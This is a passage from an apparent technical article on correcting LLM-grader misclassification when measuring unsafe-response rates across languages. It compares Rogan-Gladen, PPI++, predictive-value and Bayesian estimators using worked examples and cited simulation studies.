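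The interval for B is therefore 0% to 10.4%, and the same steps give 1.7% to 7.7% for A. Both are close to the simple intervals because these validation samples are fairly large. The invented observations matter much more when a sample contains no errors.

*Handling misclassification in statistical analysis* (Hársfalvi, 2025), a thesis supervised by Reiczigel, tests the interval in 5,625 simulated settings, including some with prevalences as low as 0.5% or validation samples as small as 30. The interval contained the true prevalence at least 95% of the time in 82% of the settings, and less than 94% of the time in only 12 settings.

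### No observed false alarms

Suppose the validation sample in language A had only 50 safe responses. With a true specificity of 98%, there is a 36% chance that the grader would label all 50 as safe. The measured specificity would then be 100%, so the correction would remove no false positives. If the other counts stayed the same, the corrected rate would be 6.4% / 0.90, or 7.1%, which is further from the true 5% than the uncorrected 6.4%.

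The simple interval makes this worse because its specificity term, Sp(1 − Sp)/m0, is zero when Sp is 100%, which leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. The resulting interval, 5.3% to 8.9%, excludes the true rate. The Lang-Reiczigel method estimates specificity from 51 of 52 instead of 50 of 50 and gives an interval of 0.7% to 9.7%.

Signs of this problem include a reported specificity of exactly 100%, or a corrected rate that is higher than the apparent rate when unsafe answers are rare. A grader that correctly judges 50 out of 50 safe answers could still have a specificity of about 94%, and nearly all of the flags in A could then be false alarms.

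Real validation samples are sometimes even smaller. Hársfalvi reanalyses a survey of a parasite in house finches, in which 51 of 2,971 birds (1.7%) tested positive. The validation study tested 20 uninfected birds, all of which tested negative, and found a sensitivity of 97%. The corrected prevalence is 1.8%, with a Lang-Reiczigel interval from 0% to 5.3%.

That upper limit is higher than it needs to be. Even if every positive result were genuine, the prevalence could be only about 1.7% / 0.97, or 1.8%, plus sampling error. Hársfalvi's profile-likelihood interval makes better use of this information. It includes each prevalence for which the best-fitting sensitivity and specificity match all the data well enough. For the finches, the interval runs from 0% to 2.3%.

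In Hársfalvi's simulations, profile-likelihood intervals were on average 7.8% shorter than Lang-Reiczigel intervals when the true prevalence was 2% or less, with similar coverage. This makes them attractive for models that rarely give unsafe answers, although Lang-Reiczigel intervals are easier to calculate by hand.

### Tests on simulated grades and real votes

Lee and colleagues also tested the corrected interval in the simulation where the interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. In each repetition, they estimated the grader's error rates, which were set at 30% and 10%, from 200 validation responses, half of them correct. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at all 21 accuracies tested, and results were similar for three other combinations of error rates.

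The simulation confirms that the formulas work when their assumptions hold. The simulated grader had the same error rates on the test and validation responses, so the simulation could not show what happens when those rates differ.

A second test used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues estimated how often each of six models beat a randomly chosen opponent, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and treating the human votes as the truth. They split the votes at random 100 times, each time using 10% to measure the grader's errors and 90% to test the correction, and averaged the results.

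The raw win rates were noticeably biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models with similar win rates. The random split also made the validation votes representative of the test votes, which a safety evaluator who borrows an existing labelled set can't assume.

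### Estimates below zero

If the apparent rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative. Suppose the annotators in language B had found 30 false alarms instead of 20 among the 200 safe validation responses. Specificity would be 85%, and the corrected rate would be (0.14 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75, or −1.3%.

With samples of this size, the estimate for B is negative by chance about one time in 20. If the true rate were 1% instead of 5%, it would be negative about a third of the time. In the example with 30 false alarms, the standard error is 3.7 points, so an estimate of −1.3% is not surprising. The Lang-Reiczigel interval runs from 0% to 5.3%, which includes the true rate of 5%.

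An estimate far below zero is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 false alarms among the 200, the corrected rate would be −16.9%, almost three standard errors below zero. More likely, the grader's specificity is lower on the validation responses than on the benchmark, perhaps because the validation responses came from harder prompts or because someone changed the grader's instructions in between. According to Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, such estimates are inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Flor and colleagues advise that it may be better to leave the rate uncorrected until the accuracy figures have been clarified.

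They also point to an Australian survey of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* that reported only apparent prevalences. Correcting for the test's published error rates would have made the estimated prevalence negative in two age groups. Readers could not tell from the uncorrected table that the test's stated accuracy was incompatible with the survey data.

Evaluators usually replace a negative estimate with zero, and the code that Lee and colleagues provide does so automatically. This hides the warning and biases the results upwards, because it raises the low estimates without lowering the high ones. If the true rate in B were 1%, the truncated estimates would average about 1.7%. It's better to publish the negative value alongside the truncated one.

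### Graders close to chance

The standard error has J in its denominator, so the correction becomes very imprecise when the grader can barely tell safe and unsafe responses apart. The next table keeps the true rate at 5% and the sample sizes at 1,000, 200 and 50.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Apparent rate | Standard error of corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 0.88 | 6.4% | 1.4 points |
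| 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| 70% | 80% | 0.50 | 22.5% | 6.0 points |
| 50% | 70% | 0.20 | 31.0% | 17.1 points |
| 50% | 55% | 0.05 | 45.3% | 74 points |

The last figure is unreliable because the delta method's straight-line approximation is inaccurate when J is this uncertain. In practice, the data contain almost no information about the true rate.

On Gemma's answers to Fiedler's biology questions, the grader's estimated J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the grader may have been no better than chance. The corrected interval for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

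A very wide interval usually reveals this problem, but the corrected rate may look reasonable. Flor and colleagues note that the formula can return a value between 0 and 1 even when the estimated J is negative. For example, a grader with 40% sensitivity and 50% specificity flags safe responses more often than unsafe ones, yet an apparent rate of 49% would give a corrected rate of 10%. Evaluators should therefore publish J with its interval. In language B, a simple interval for J runs from about 0.71 to 0.89, well above zero.

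### When correction increases the error

Correction removes a systematic error but adds random error from the validation sample. Matthias Greiner showed in a 2003 conference paper, cited by Fiedler, that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one. Mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true value and equals the squared bias plus the variance. Greiner derived the result from a second-order approximation and confirmed it by simulation.

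The next table shows how this can happen in the running example. It gives the root mean squared error in percentage points, and every case uses 50 unsafe validation responses.

| | Raw rate | Corrected, 200 safe validation responses | Corrected, 50 safe validation responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Language B | 9.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In language A, the raw rate is only 1.4 points too high, so the correction has little bias to remove. With 50 safe validation responses, the corrected rate is less accurate on average than the raw rate, and the two are equally accurate at about 130. In language B, the raw rate is 9 points too high, and the correction improves accuracy even with 50.

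The extra error is almost all variance. The corrected rate also has a small bias, because dividing by an estimated J is a nonlinear operation, but in B this bias is only about −0.05 points with 200 safe validation responses. Lee and colleagues show that when a grader's sensitivity and specificity both equal q and the validation sample is split equally between the two labels, correction reduces bias once the sample exceeds roughly 2q/(2q − 1)² responses. That is about 3 responses when q is 90% and 30 when q is 60%.

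Greiner's result is a reason to collect more safe validation responses, but it doesn't justify reporting the raw rate alone. Without a good estimate of specificity, an evaluator can't know that the raw rate is only slightly wrong. Publishing the raw and corrected rates with the validation counts lets readers see how much the correction changed the rate and how uncertain the correction is.

### A Bayesian version

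A Bayesian analysis avoids negative estimates by considering only true rates between 0% and 100%. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true rates before seeing the benchmark results, and updates it to a posterior distribution. The model that Flor and colleagues tested has four parts, shown here with the counts for language B:

- θ ~ Beta(1, 1)
- Se ~ Beta(46, 6)
- Sp ~ Beta(181, 21)
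- number of flags ~ Binomial(1,000, Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ))

A Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1. Beta(1, 1) treats all true rates as equally likely. The distributions for sensitivity and specificity come from the validation sample. Each has two parameters, the number of correct verdicts plus one and the number of incorrect verdicts plus one. The last line is the apparent-rate equation applied to 1,000 responses.

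Software then draws many combinations of θ, Se and Sp, favouring those that fit the 140 observed flags and the validation counts. Draws with a lower specificity tend to have a lower true rate, so the spread of θ across the draws includes the uncertainty about the grader. For language B, θ averages about 5%, and the shortest interval containing 95% of the draws runs from 0% to about 9%.

In the simulations by Flor and colleagues, the Rogan-Gladen estimate fell outside the possible range in 4% of data sets. The Bayesian estimate did better in those cases, with errors spread fairly evenly around zero. It also did slightly better overall, and the coverage of its intervals centred on 95%.

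Hársfalvi reran the comparison on the same 1,000 parameter combinations and found less favourable results for the Bayesian interval. Its coverage fell below 93% in 7.7% of the combinations and was as low as 88.4%, while the Lang-Reiczigel interval's coverage fell below 93% in 0.1%. The two findings are compatible, since coverage can be right on average and too low in particular settings. Neither provides much evidence about safety benchmarks, because the simulated prevalences were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so only about one in 20 was below 5%.

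The finch survey shows one such risk. Its Bayesian interval, 0% to 1.9%, barely extends above the point estimate of 1.8%, although specificity was estimated from only 20 birds. An evaluator with similarly sparse validation data could calculate several intervals and report how far they differ. The Bristol Vaccine Centre offers free R software for this, with the Lang-Reiczigel method, a resampling method and a full Bayesian model.

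A uniform prior on the true rate has a mean of 50%, far above most models' unsafe rates on plain requests. The data in language B largely override this prior, but if the grader's J were near zero, the estimate would drift towards 50%. A quick check is to rerun the model with a prior that favours low rates, such as Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. If the estimate changes substantially, it depends more on the prior than on the human labels.

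## Other correction estimators and when to prefer them

The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses human labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. If the labelled responses are a random sample of the benchmark's responses, the labels also show directly how often the model answers unsafely. Several other estimators use this information, and the best of them are much more precise than Rogan-Gladen when unsafe answers are rare.

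Suppose the evaluator in language B collects 250 more responses to prompts drawn at random from the same source as the 1,000 in the benchmark run, and annotators label all 250. As before, the true rate is 5%, the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and it flags 14.0% of the 1,000. The labelled sample turns out like this:

| | Grader: unsafe | Grader: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
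| Human reference: unsafe | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Human reference: safe | 30 | 208 | 238 |
| Total | 41 | 209 | 250 |

The grader happened to raise 30 false alarms here, when about 24 would be typical. Roughly one sample in ten contains 30 or more. The measured specificity is therefore 87.4% instead of 90%, which pulls the Rogan-Gladen estimate down to 1.8%.

### Human labels alone

The simplest alternative ignores the grader and reports the share of the m labelled responses that annotators called unsafe:

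θ = unsafe labels / m

Here that is 12 of 250, or 4.8%. The variance is θ(1 − θ)/m, which gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points at a true rate of 5%. A correction that uses the grader is worth using only if its standard error is smaller than this, and some corrections don't meet that condition.

### The difference estimator in PPI

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a family of estimators that start from the grader's average and adjust it by the grader's mean error on a human-labelled sample. For a rate, the basic version is

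θ = p − (f − h)

where p is the share flagged in the benchmark run, f is the share flagged in the labelled sample, and h is the share of that sample that annotators called unsafe. In the example, the grader flagged 41 responses and the annotators called 12 unsafe, an excess of 29 in 250, or 11.6 points. Subtracting this from 14.0% leaves 2.4%.

This estimator does not require the grader's sensitivity or specificity, and on a random sample it is unbiased at any sample size. But random variation in the grader's errors still affects it. The surplus of false alarms lowered it almost as far as the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

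### PPI++

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ (lambda) that depends on how useful the grader is:

θ = h + λ(p − f)

The estimate starts from the human labels. The term p − f then shows whether the labelled sample happened to contain more or fewer flagged responses than the benchmark run. With λ at 0, the formula gives human labels alone, and with λ at 1 it gives basic PPI. The weight with the lowest variance is

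λ = Cov(human label, grader label) / [(1 + m/n) · Var(grader label)]

where n is the number of responses in the benchmark run. In the example, the covariance is 0.036, the variance is 0.124 and m/n is 0.25, so λ is 0.23. The labelled sample has 2.4 points too many flagged responses, and PPI++ lowers the human estimate by 0.23 × 2.4, or about 0.6 points, to 4.2%.

The small weight makes sense because most flags in language B are false. On average, 32% of flagged responses are unsafe, compared with 0.6% of unflagged ones. An extra flag should therefore count as about a third of an unsafe response, but basic PPI counts it as a whole one.

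Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the tuned version is at least as precise as human labels alone in large samples. In their simulations, PPI++ performed like basic PPI when predictions were accurate, like human labels alone when they were very noisy, and clearly better than both in between. But when there are few unsafe responses, λ is a rough estimate. If the labelled sample contains none, the covariance is zero, so PPI++ reports 0%, as human labels alone would.

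### Predictive values

Another approach asks what a flag means. Some share of flagged responses is unsafe, some smaller share of unflagged responses is unsafe too, and the true rate is the weighted sum:

θ = p · Pr(unsafe given flagged) + (1 − p) · Pr(unsafe given not flagged)

In the example, this is 0.14 × 11/41 + 0.86 × 1/209, or 4.2%. This estimator is equivalent to the weighted counts we used earlier to correct verification bias.

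Official statisticians use the predictive-value estimator to count things that a classifier has sorted, such as houses with solar panels in satellite images. In *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias*, Kloos, Meertens and colleagues (2021) prove that on a reasonably large random sample it always has a lower mean squared error than Rogan-Gladen unless the classifier is perfect. One of their simulations resembles a safety benchmark once the two classes are swapped. The rarer class makes up 2% of cases, the classifier has 94% sensitivity and 97% specificity for it, and 1,000 cases have true labels. The uncorrected rate is 2.8 points too high. The root mean squared error is 0.36 points for predictive values, 0.44 for the true labels alone and 0.60 for Rogan-Gladen, so even with a grader this good, Rogan-Gladen can be less accurate than using the true labels alone.

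Predictive values also suit samples drawn separately from flagged and unflagged responses, since each group then measures its own term in the formula. The best split depends only on the grader:

flagged labels / unflagged labels = √[Se(1 − Sp) / ((1 − Se)Sp)]

When sensitivity and specificity are equal, as in language B, the ratio is 1, so 250 labels would cover 125 flagged and 125 unflagged responses, although only 14% of all responses are flagged.

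### Maximum likelihood and the efficiency limit

Maximum likelihood chooses the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed labels most probable, including the grader's labels on responses that nobody read. With two labels and a random sample, this gives the predictive-value formula with the flagged share taken from all 1,250 responses. In the example, the grader flagged 181 responses, or 14.5%, and the estimated true rate is 4.3%.

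In large samples, there is a lower limit on the variance of any well-behaved estimator. An estimator built on the efficient influence function, which describes how much each observation should move the estimate, reaches that limit. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives this estimator for language-model graders. The estimator assigns each response an estimated probability of being unsafe given the grader's verdict, averages these probabilities over all responses, and adds the average of label minus probability over the labelled responses. When there are two possible labels, the estimator matches maximum likelihood, and PPI++ converges on the same precision. An evaluator with a random sample of labelled responses can choose among these methods for convenience, and free software exists for all of them.

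### Standard errors with 250 labels

The next table gives each method's expected standard error, in percentage points, when using 1,000 graded responses and 250 human labels. The third column shows how many randomly chosen human labels would give the same precision in language B without a grader.

| Method and labelled sample | Standard error in B | Equivalent human labels in B | Standard error in A |
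|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, random | 2.7 | 63 | 1.4 |
| Basic PPI, random | 2.2 | 97 | 1.2 |
| Human labels alone, random | 1.4 | 250 | 1.4 |
| PPI++ or maximum likelihood, random | 1.2 | 313 | 1.0 |
| Predictive values, random | 1.2 | 308 | 1.0 |
| Predictive values, sampled by verdict | 0.9 | 591 | 0.8 |

In the last row, annotators label 125 flagged and 125 unflagged responses in B. In A, they label all 64 flagged responses and 186 unflagged ones.

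These figures come from the variance formulas. The Rogan-Gladen formula is the one given earlier, now with an average of 12.5 unsafe and 237.5 safe validation responses. For the others,

Basic PPI: p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − θ)²]/m

PPI++: [θ(1 − θ)/m] · [1 − ρ²/(1 + m/n)]

Predictive values: p²·a(1 − a)/m_F + (1 − p)²·b(1 − b)/m_P + (a − b)²·p(1 − p)/n

Here d is the share of responses on which the grader and annotators disagree, and ρ is the correlation between their labels. a and b are the shares of flagged and unflagged responses that are unsafe, and m_F and m_P are the numbers of responses labelled in each group.

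The change from 1.2 to 0.9 points comes from the sampling plan, not the formula, since predictive values do no better than PPI++ on a random sample. Choosing which responses people read helps more than choosing how to combine the labels.

### Why two of the corrections lose to human labels

In language B, applying Rogan-Gladen with human labels for 250 random responses is only as precise as labeling 63 random responses and not using the grader. This is because annotators call 5% of responses unsafe, so the share of unsafe labels varies little between samples. The grader misclassifies 10% of responses, and its errors vary more. Both basic PPI and Rogan-Gladen have to use the human labels to estimate the effect of those errors before they can subtract it.

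For PPI, the comparison comes down to the grader's errors against the unsafe responses themselves. Even with unlimited graded responses, it beats human labels alone only if

d − (p − θ)² < θ(1 − θ)

At low rates, this roughly means that unsafe responses must be more common than grader errors. With the grader in language B, the true rate would have to exceed about 10.5%.

Rogan-Gladen also divides by J, which magnifies the noise. Lee and colleagues work out when it does better than human labels alone for a grader whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q, again assuming unlimited graded responses. The condition is θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)², where θ is the true rate. With q at 90%, the true rate must be between 16.9% and 83.1%. At a true rate of 5%, q must be at least about 96%. If q is below about 85%, the correction does worse than human labels alone at every true rate.

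Language A's grader makes fewer errors, which is why basic PPI already beats human labels there and Rogan-Gladen roughly ties with them.

### Too few missed responses for a normal approximation

The standard error of 0.9 points is low, but it relies on a normal approximation that works badly here. Only 0.6% of unflagged responses in B are unsafe, so a sample of 125 contains 0.7 unsafe responses on average, and nearly half of such samples contain none. Each unsafe response found adds 0.7 points to the estimate.

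Suppose annotators find 40 unsafe responses among the 125 flagged ones and none among the 125 unflagged. The estimate is 0.14 × 40/125, or 4.5%, and the simple 95% interval runs from 3.1% to 5.8%. This interval is calculated as if the unflagged group had no unsafe responses at all. But an exact binomial interval for zero cases in 125 extends to 2.9% of the unflagged group, which would add another 2.5% of all responses. The true rate could therefore plausibly be around 7%.

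An evaluator should calculate an exact or Bayesian interval for the unflagged group and include it when calculating the final range. If the true rate were 1%, the expected number of unsafe responses among the 125 would be only 0.14, and the upper limit would depend almost entirely on how many unflagged responses people had read.

### The disagreement over Rogan-Gladen

Two research groups make seemingly opposite recommendations. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026) proves that basic PPI has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen whenever the grader is better than chance but imperfect, and that PPI++ has a lower variance still. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen because the other estimators become biased when the validation sample's unsafe rate differs from the test set's.

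Both results are correct, but they apply to different samples. The variance proof assumes that the responses given human labels were chosen at random. The bias result assumes that the unsafe rate differs between the two sets while the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

In the Rogan-Gladen example, the unsafe share of language B's validation sample was deliberately raised to 20%. The next table shows the estimate each estimator would produce if the evaluator wrongly treated that sample as random.

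| Estimator | What must match between the two sets | Estimate (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Unsafe rate | 20.0% |
| Basic PPI | Flagged share minus unsafe share | 8.0% |
| PPI++ | Unsafe share and flagged share | 11.0% |
| Predictive values | Unsafe share among flagged and among unflagged responses | 12.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 5.0% |

More labels would not help. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, show that the bias of the predictive-value estimator is, to a close approximation,

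bias = (θ_v − θ) · [(1 − θ_v)Sp(1 − Sp) + θ_v·Se(1 − Se)] / [p_v(1 − p_v)]

where θ_v and p_v are the unsafe and flagged shares in the validation sample. The sample size doesn't appear. In the example, the difference in unsafe rates is 15 points and the fraction is 0.47, so 7 points of the difference survive the correction.

Small differences matter less because Rogan-Gladen, though robust to them, has a larger variance. With 250 labels in language B, the predictive-value estimator has the lower mean squared error when the validation sample's unsafe rate is between about 2% and 9%. Outside that range, Rogan-Gladen is more accurate. More labels narrow the range because they reduce the variance but not the predictive-value estimator's bias. Meertens and colleagues found one exception in their calculations. When the class was rare, the labelled sample was small and the classifier was close to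 chance, the predictive-value estimator did better however large the shift was.

A test with a real grader produced the same trade-off. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compares Rogan-Gladen with a method that calibrates the grader's numerical scores against trusted labels, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. When the calibration and test sets had matching class balance, the calibration method's root mean squared error was 0.009 and Rogan-Gladen's was 0.032. When the calibration set was 30% or 70% positive, compared with about 51% for the test set, the calibration method was off by 0.14 in either direction, while Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007. This test changed only the class balance, so it provides little evidence about what happens when the grader's error rates also change.

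### When each assumption holds for a language

If annotators label a random sample of the evaluated model's responses in the language concerned, all the assumptions in the table hold, apart from sampling error. Rogan-Gladen's robustness is then unnecessary, so its extra variance brings no benefit. Sampling by the grader's verdict is equally safe for estimating predictive values.

When the labels come from somewhere else, such as an existing set of difficult cases, their unsafe rate will almost certainly differ from the rate in the responses being measured, which rules out the other estimators. Rogan-Gladen may still be usable, depending on why the rates differ. Meertens and colleagues argue that error rates stay stable when the true class causes the features that the classifier uses, as a disease causes its symptoms. With model responses, the causation runs the other way, because annotators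 label a response unsafe based on what it contains. If a validation set has more unsafe responses because it has more jailbreaking prompts, sensitivity and specificity will probably change along with the unsafe rate.

A change in the unsafe rate alone is therefore a rather idealised case for safety benchmarks. It is most plausible when the prompts, model and language stay the same and more safe and unsafe responses are added without favouring easy or hard ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* leaves this kind of shift to future work and gives deployment in new cultural or geographic contexts as a possible example.

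Estimators other than Rogan-Gladen can also handle shifted rates. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) estimates the share of plankton in images after that share had changed between two years. A version of PPI designed for such shifts gave by far the widest interval, and newer estimators for the same kind of shift gave much narrower ones. These newer estimators are not yet routinely used for language-model graders.

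### Reusing labels for later models

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to use this year's labels to correct the unsafe-response rate measured for next year's model. Rogan-Gladen allows this in principle, because it reuses only the grader's error rates. PPI++ and predictive values can't safely be reused this way, because their corrections depend on how often the labelled model was unsafe.

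Fiedler warns that this saving depends on the grader's error rates being stable across models. In simulations comparing two models, Fiedler applied the error rates from one model to both. When the grader's J was 0.3 on the first model and reached 0.6 on the second, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the raw one.

An estimate of a single rate can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a new model in language B is also unsafe 5% of the time, but its safe answers are wordier and the grader's specificity on them is 87%. The grader would flag 16.9% of its responses, and correcting with the old specificity of 90% would give 8.6%. Atil and colleagues saw a classifier's share of correct flags fall sharply on other models' answers, so a three-point drop in specificity is plausible. The evaluator should label at least a modest sample of the new model's safe responses before reusing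 old error rates. Since this requires new labels anyway, it may be better to label a fresh random sample of the model's responses and use PPI++.

### More than two labels

Many graders use a third label, such as "deflected" or "incoherent". The Rogan-Gladen estimator extends to this case with a matrix M. Each column of M represents one true category and gives the share of its responses that the grader assigns to each label. The apparent shares equal M times the true shares, so multiplying the apparent shares by the inverse of M recovers the true ones.

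In language B, for example, the grader might label as unsafe 90% of unsafe responses, 4% of coherent safe responses and 20% of incoherent responses. If those categories make up 5%, 65% and 30% of the total, the apparent unsafe rate is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.30, or 13.1%. A correction that treats incoherent responses separately still works if their share changes, whereas one that uses a single specificity figure does not.

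Using three categories means estimating six error rates instead of two, and M may be hard to invert. *Extended Methods to Handle Classification Biases* (Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman, 2017) gives a sufficient condition for inverting M with three categories, which is that every kind of error is less than half as common as the correct verdict for the same true category. The paper also compares inversion with predictive values on six public datasets whose class proportions differed between the labelled and target sets. The estimates from inversion centred on the true counts but varied much more than those from predictive values, and with small samples they could be further from the truth than the raw counts.

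*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) uses separate confidence intervals for the matrix entries and the grader's label shares as constraints, instead of inverting one estimated matrix. This method is worth considering when some cells of the matrix contain only a few responses. If the sample is random, the evaluator can also avoid inversion by using predictive values, which means finding the unsafe share within each grader label and weighting it by how often the grader used that label.

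### Choosing an estimator

In the table below, "rare" means less common than the grader's errors.

| Labelled sample | Unsafe responses | Estimator | Reuse for later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the benchmark's responses | Rare | PPI++ or maximum likelihood, with human labels alone as a check | Needs new labels for each model |
| Random sample of the benchmark's responses | Common | PPI++ or maximum likelihood; basic PPI is nearly as good with an accurate grader | Needs new labels for each model |
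| Separate random samples of flagged and unflagged responses | Rare | Predictive values, with an exact or Bayesian interval for the unflagged group | Needs new labels for each model |
| Separate random samples of flagged and unflagged responses | Common | Predictive values, with the simple interval if both groups contain enough unsafe responses | Needs new labels for each model |
| Existing set with a different unsafe rate | Rare | Rogan-Gladen if specificity plausibly carries over and the set has many safe responses; otherwise a new random sample | Possible after checking specificity on the new model |
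| Existing set with a different unsafe rate | Common | Rogan-Gladen if sensitivity and specificity both plausibly carry over | Possible after checking both on the new model |

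## Comparing corrected rates between languages

To compare two languages, an evaluator corrects each language's rate with a validation sample from that language, then subtracts one corrected rate from the other. In the running example, both corrected rates are 5.0%, so the apparent gap of 7.6 percentage points between languages B and A becomes zero.

### How uncertain the corrected gap is

If the two languages have separate validation samples and unrelated prompts, chance errors in one corrected rate are independent of those in the other, and the variances add:

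Var(θ_B − θ_A) = Var(θ_A) + Var(θ_B)

The variances are 1.97 × 10⁻⁴ for A and 8.30 × 10⁻⁴ for B, so the variance of the corrected gap is 10.27 × 10⁻⁴. The standard error is therefore 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from −6.3 to +6.3 points. The interval for the uncorrected gap, 5.0 to 10.2 points, was less than half as wide but excluded the true value. About 62% of the corrected gap's variance comes from the 200 safe validation responses in B.

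After this correction, the benchmark no longer gives evidence that the model is less safe in B, but it doesn't show that the model is equally safe in both languages. A true gap of 6 points would fit the data, and with that gap the unsafe rate in B could be more than twice the rate in A. A comparison this imprecise would fail to detect a true gap of 5 points about two times in three.

An evaluator who wants to claim that two rates are equal has to choose a margin in advance, the largest gap that would not matter in practice. The usual equivalence test supports the claim if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within the margin. Here that interval runs from −5.3 to +5.3 points, so the evaluator could claim that the rates differ by less than 6 points, but not by less than 3.

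If one of the corrected rates is negative, the evaluator should subtract the negative value itself, not zero.

### Using one language's error rates for another

Evaluators often have human labels in English but few or none in other languages. They can use the English error rates for another language only if the grader's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues consider this plausible when evaluators use the same grader and instructions for both sets of responses. A multilingual benchmark also keeps the grader and instructions fixed, but the grader has to read different languages, so its error rates may differ.

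If the evaluator corrects language B's rate with the sensitivity and specificity measured in language A, the corrected rate is (0.14 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88, or 13.6%, and the gap between the languages grows to 8.6 points. Other ways of sharing the validation data give no better results.

| Error rates used | Corrected rate in A | Corrected rate in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each language's own | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
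| A's for both | 5.0% | 13.6% | +8.6 points |
| B's for both | −4.5% | 5.0% | +9.5 points |
| Both samples pooled | 0.5% | 9.5% | +9.0 points |

The gap grows because the shared specificity cancels in the subtraction, as Fiedler shows, and leaves only the apparent gap divided by J:

corrected gap = (p_B − p_A) / J

Since J is below 1 for any imperfect grader, shared validation always enlarges the apparent gap between languages. This is the right adjustment when the grader's error rates are the same in both languages, because equal errors shrink the true gap to J times its size. When the error rates differ, the formula magnifies the distortion this causes along with any true gap.

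The size of the bias follows from the general equation for the apparent gap. Its sensitivity and specificity terms are the part of p_B that A's error rates cannot account for. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides that part by J_A, so the bias in B's corrected rate is

bias = [θ_B(Se_B − Se_A) − (1 − θ_B)(Sp_B − Sp_A)] / J_A

A's corrected rate has no such bias, so the gap is wrong by the full error in B's rate. In the example, the sensitivities are equal and the specificity is 8 points lower in B, so the error is 0.95 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 8.6 points. Each additional point of specificity lost in B would add 1.1 points. In the earlier example of a reversed gap, shared validation would change the apparent gap from −1.9 to −2.2 points, although the true gap is +7.

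Because the specificity cancels, its uncertainty drops out too. The 95% interval for the gap of 8.6 points therefore runs from about 5.5 to 11.7, half as wide as the interval from separate validation samples. The narrower interval comes from the wrong analysis, so evaluators should not choose between the two by precision.

Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ borrows labels from another group of responses, its estimate is unbiased only when its weight λ equals 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

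### Fiedler's test of shared validation

The best evidence on shared validation comes from Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same exam questions, with Mistral Large as the grader. The study compares models rather than languages, but the algebra is the same because A and B in the formulas can stand for any two groups of responses that one grader has labelled. In a multilingual benchmark, the groups are one model's answers in two languages.

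The sizes of the errors on the biology and mathematics questions don't apply to unsafe-response rates. Both models answered about three quarters of those questions correctly, so the grader's mistakes on correct answers mattered most. When unsafe answers are rare, the grader's mistakes on safe answers matter most.

Fiedler set aside a third of the questions in each subject for validation and measured accuracy on the rest. The shared version used Qwen's labels to correct both models, as an evaluator might if they had labels for an existing model but not for its challenger. The separate version used labels for both models, which took twice as many labels. Fiedler ran PPI++ with each set of labels. The next table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

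| Method | Biology (true gap +4.8) | Mathematics (true gap +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

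In biology, shared validation turned Gemma's 4.8-point lead into a 33-point deficit, with an interval far from zero. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Correcting Gemma's result with Qwen's error rates gave an accuracy of 24.4%, while its true accuracy was 76.6%.

Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided the confident wrong answer, but their interval was more than 100 points wide because the grader's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ got the sign right but overestimated the difference. When J is this low, PPI++ gives the grader little weight and relies mainly on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma's lead was probably larger than in the rest. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval but barely changed the estimate.

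Mathematics is the more worrying case because Fiedler's diagnostic, the difference in J, did not clearly show a problem. The difference was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.02 that includes zero. Shared validation still gave a statistically clear deficit of 8.9 points, even though the models were practically tied. Fiedler's version of the bias formula explains about 5 points of the error, and most of the rest is chance variation in the validation sample.

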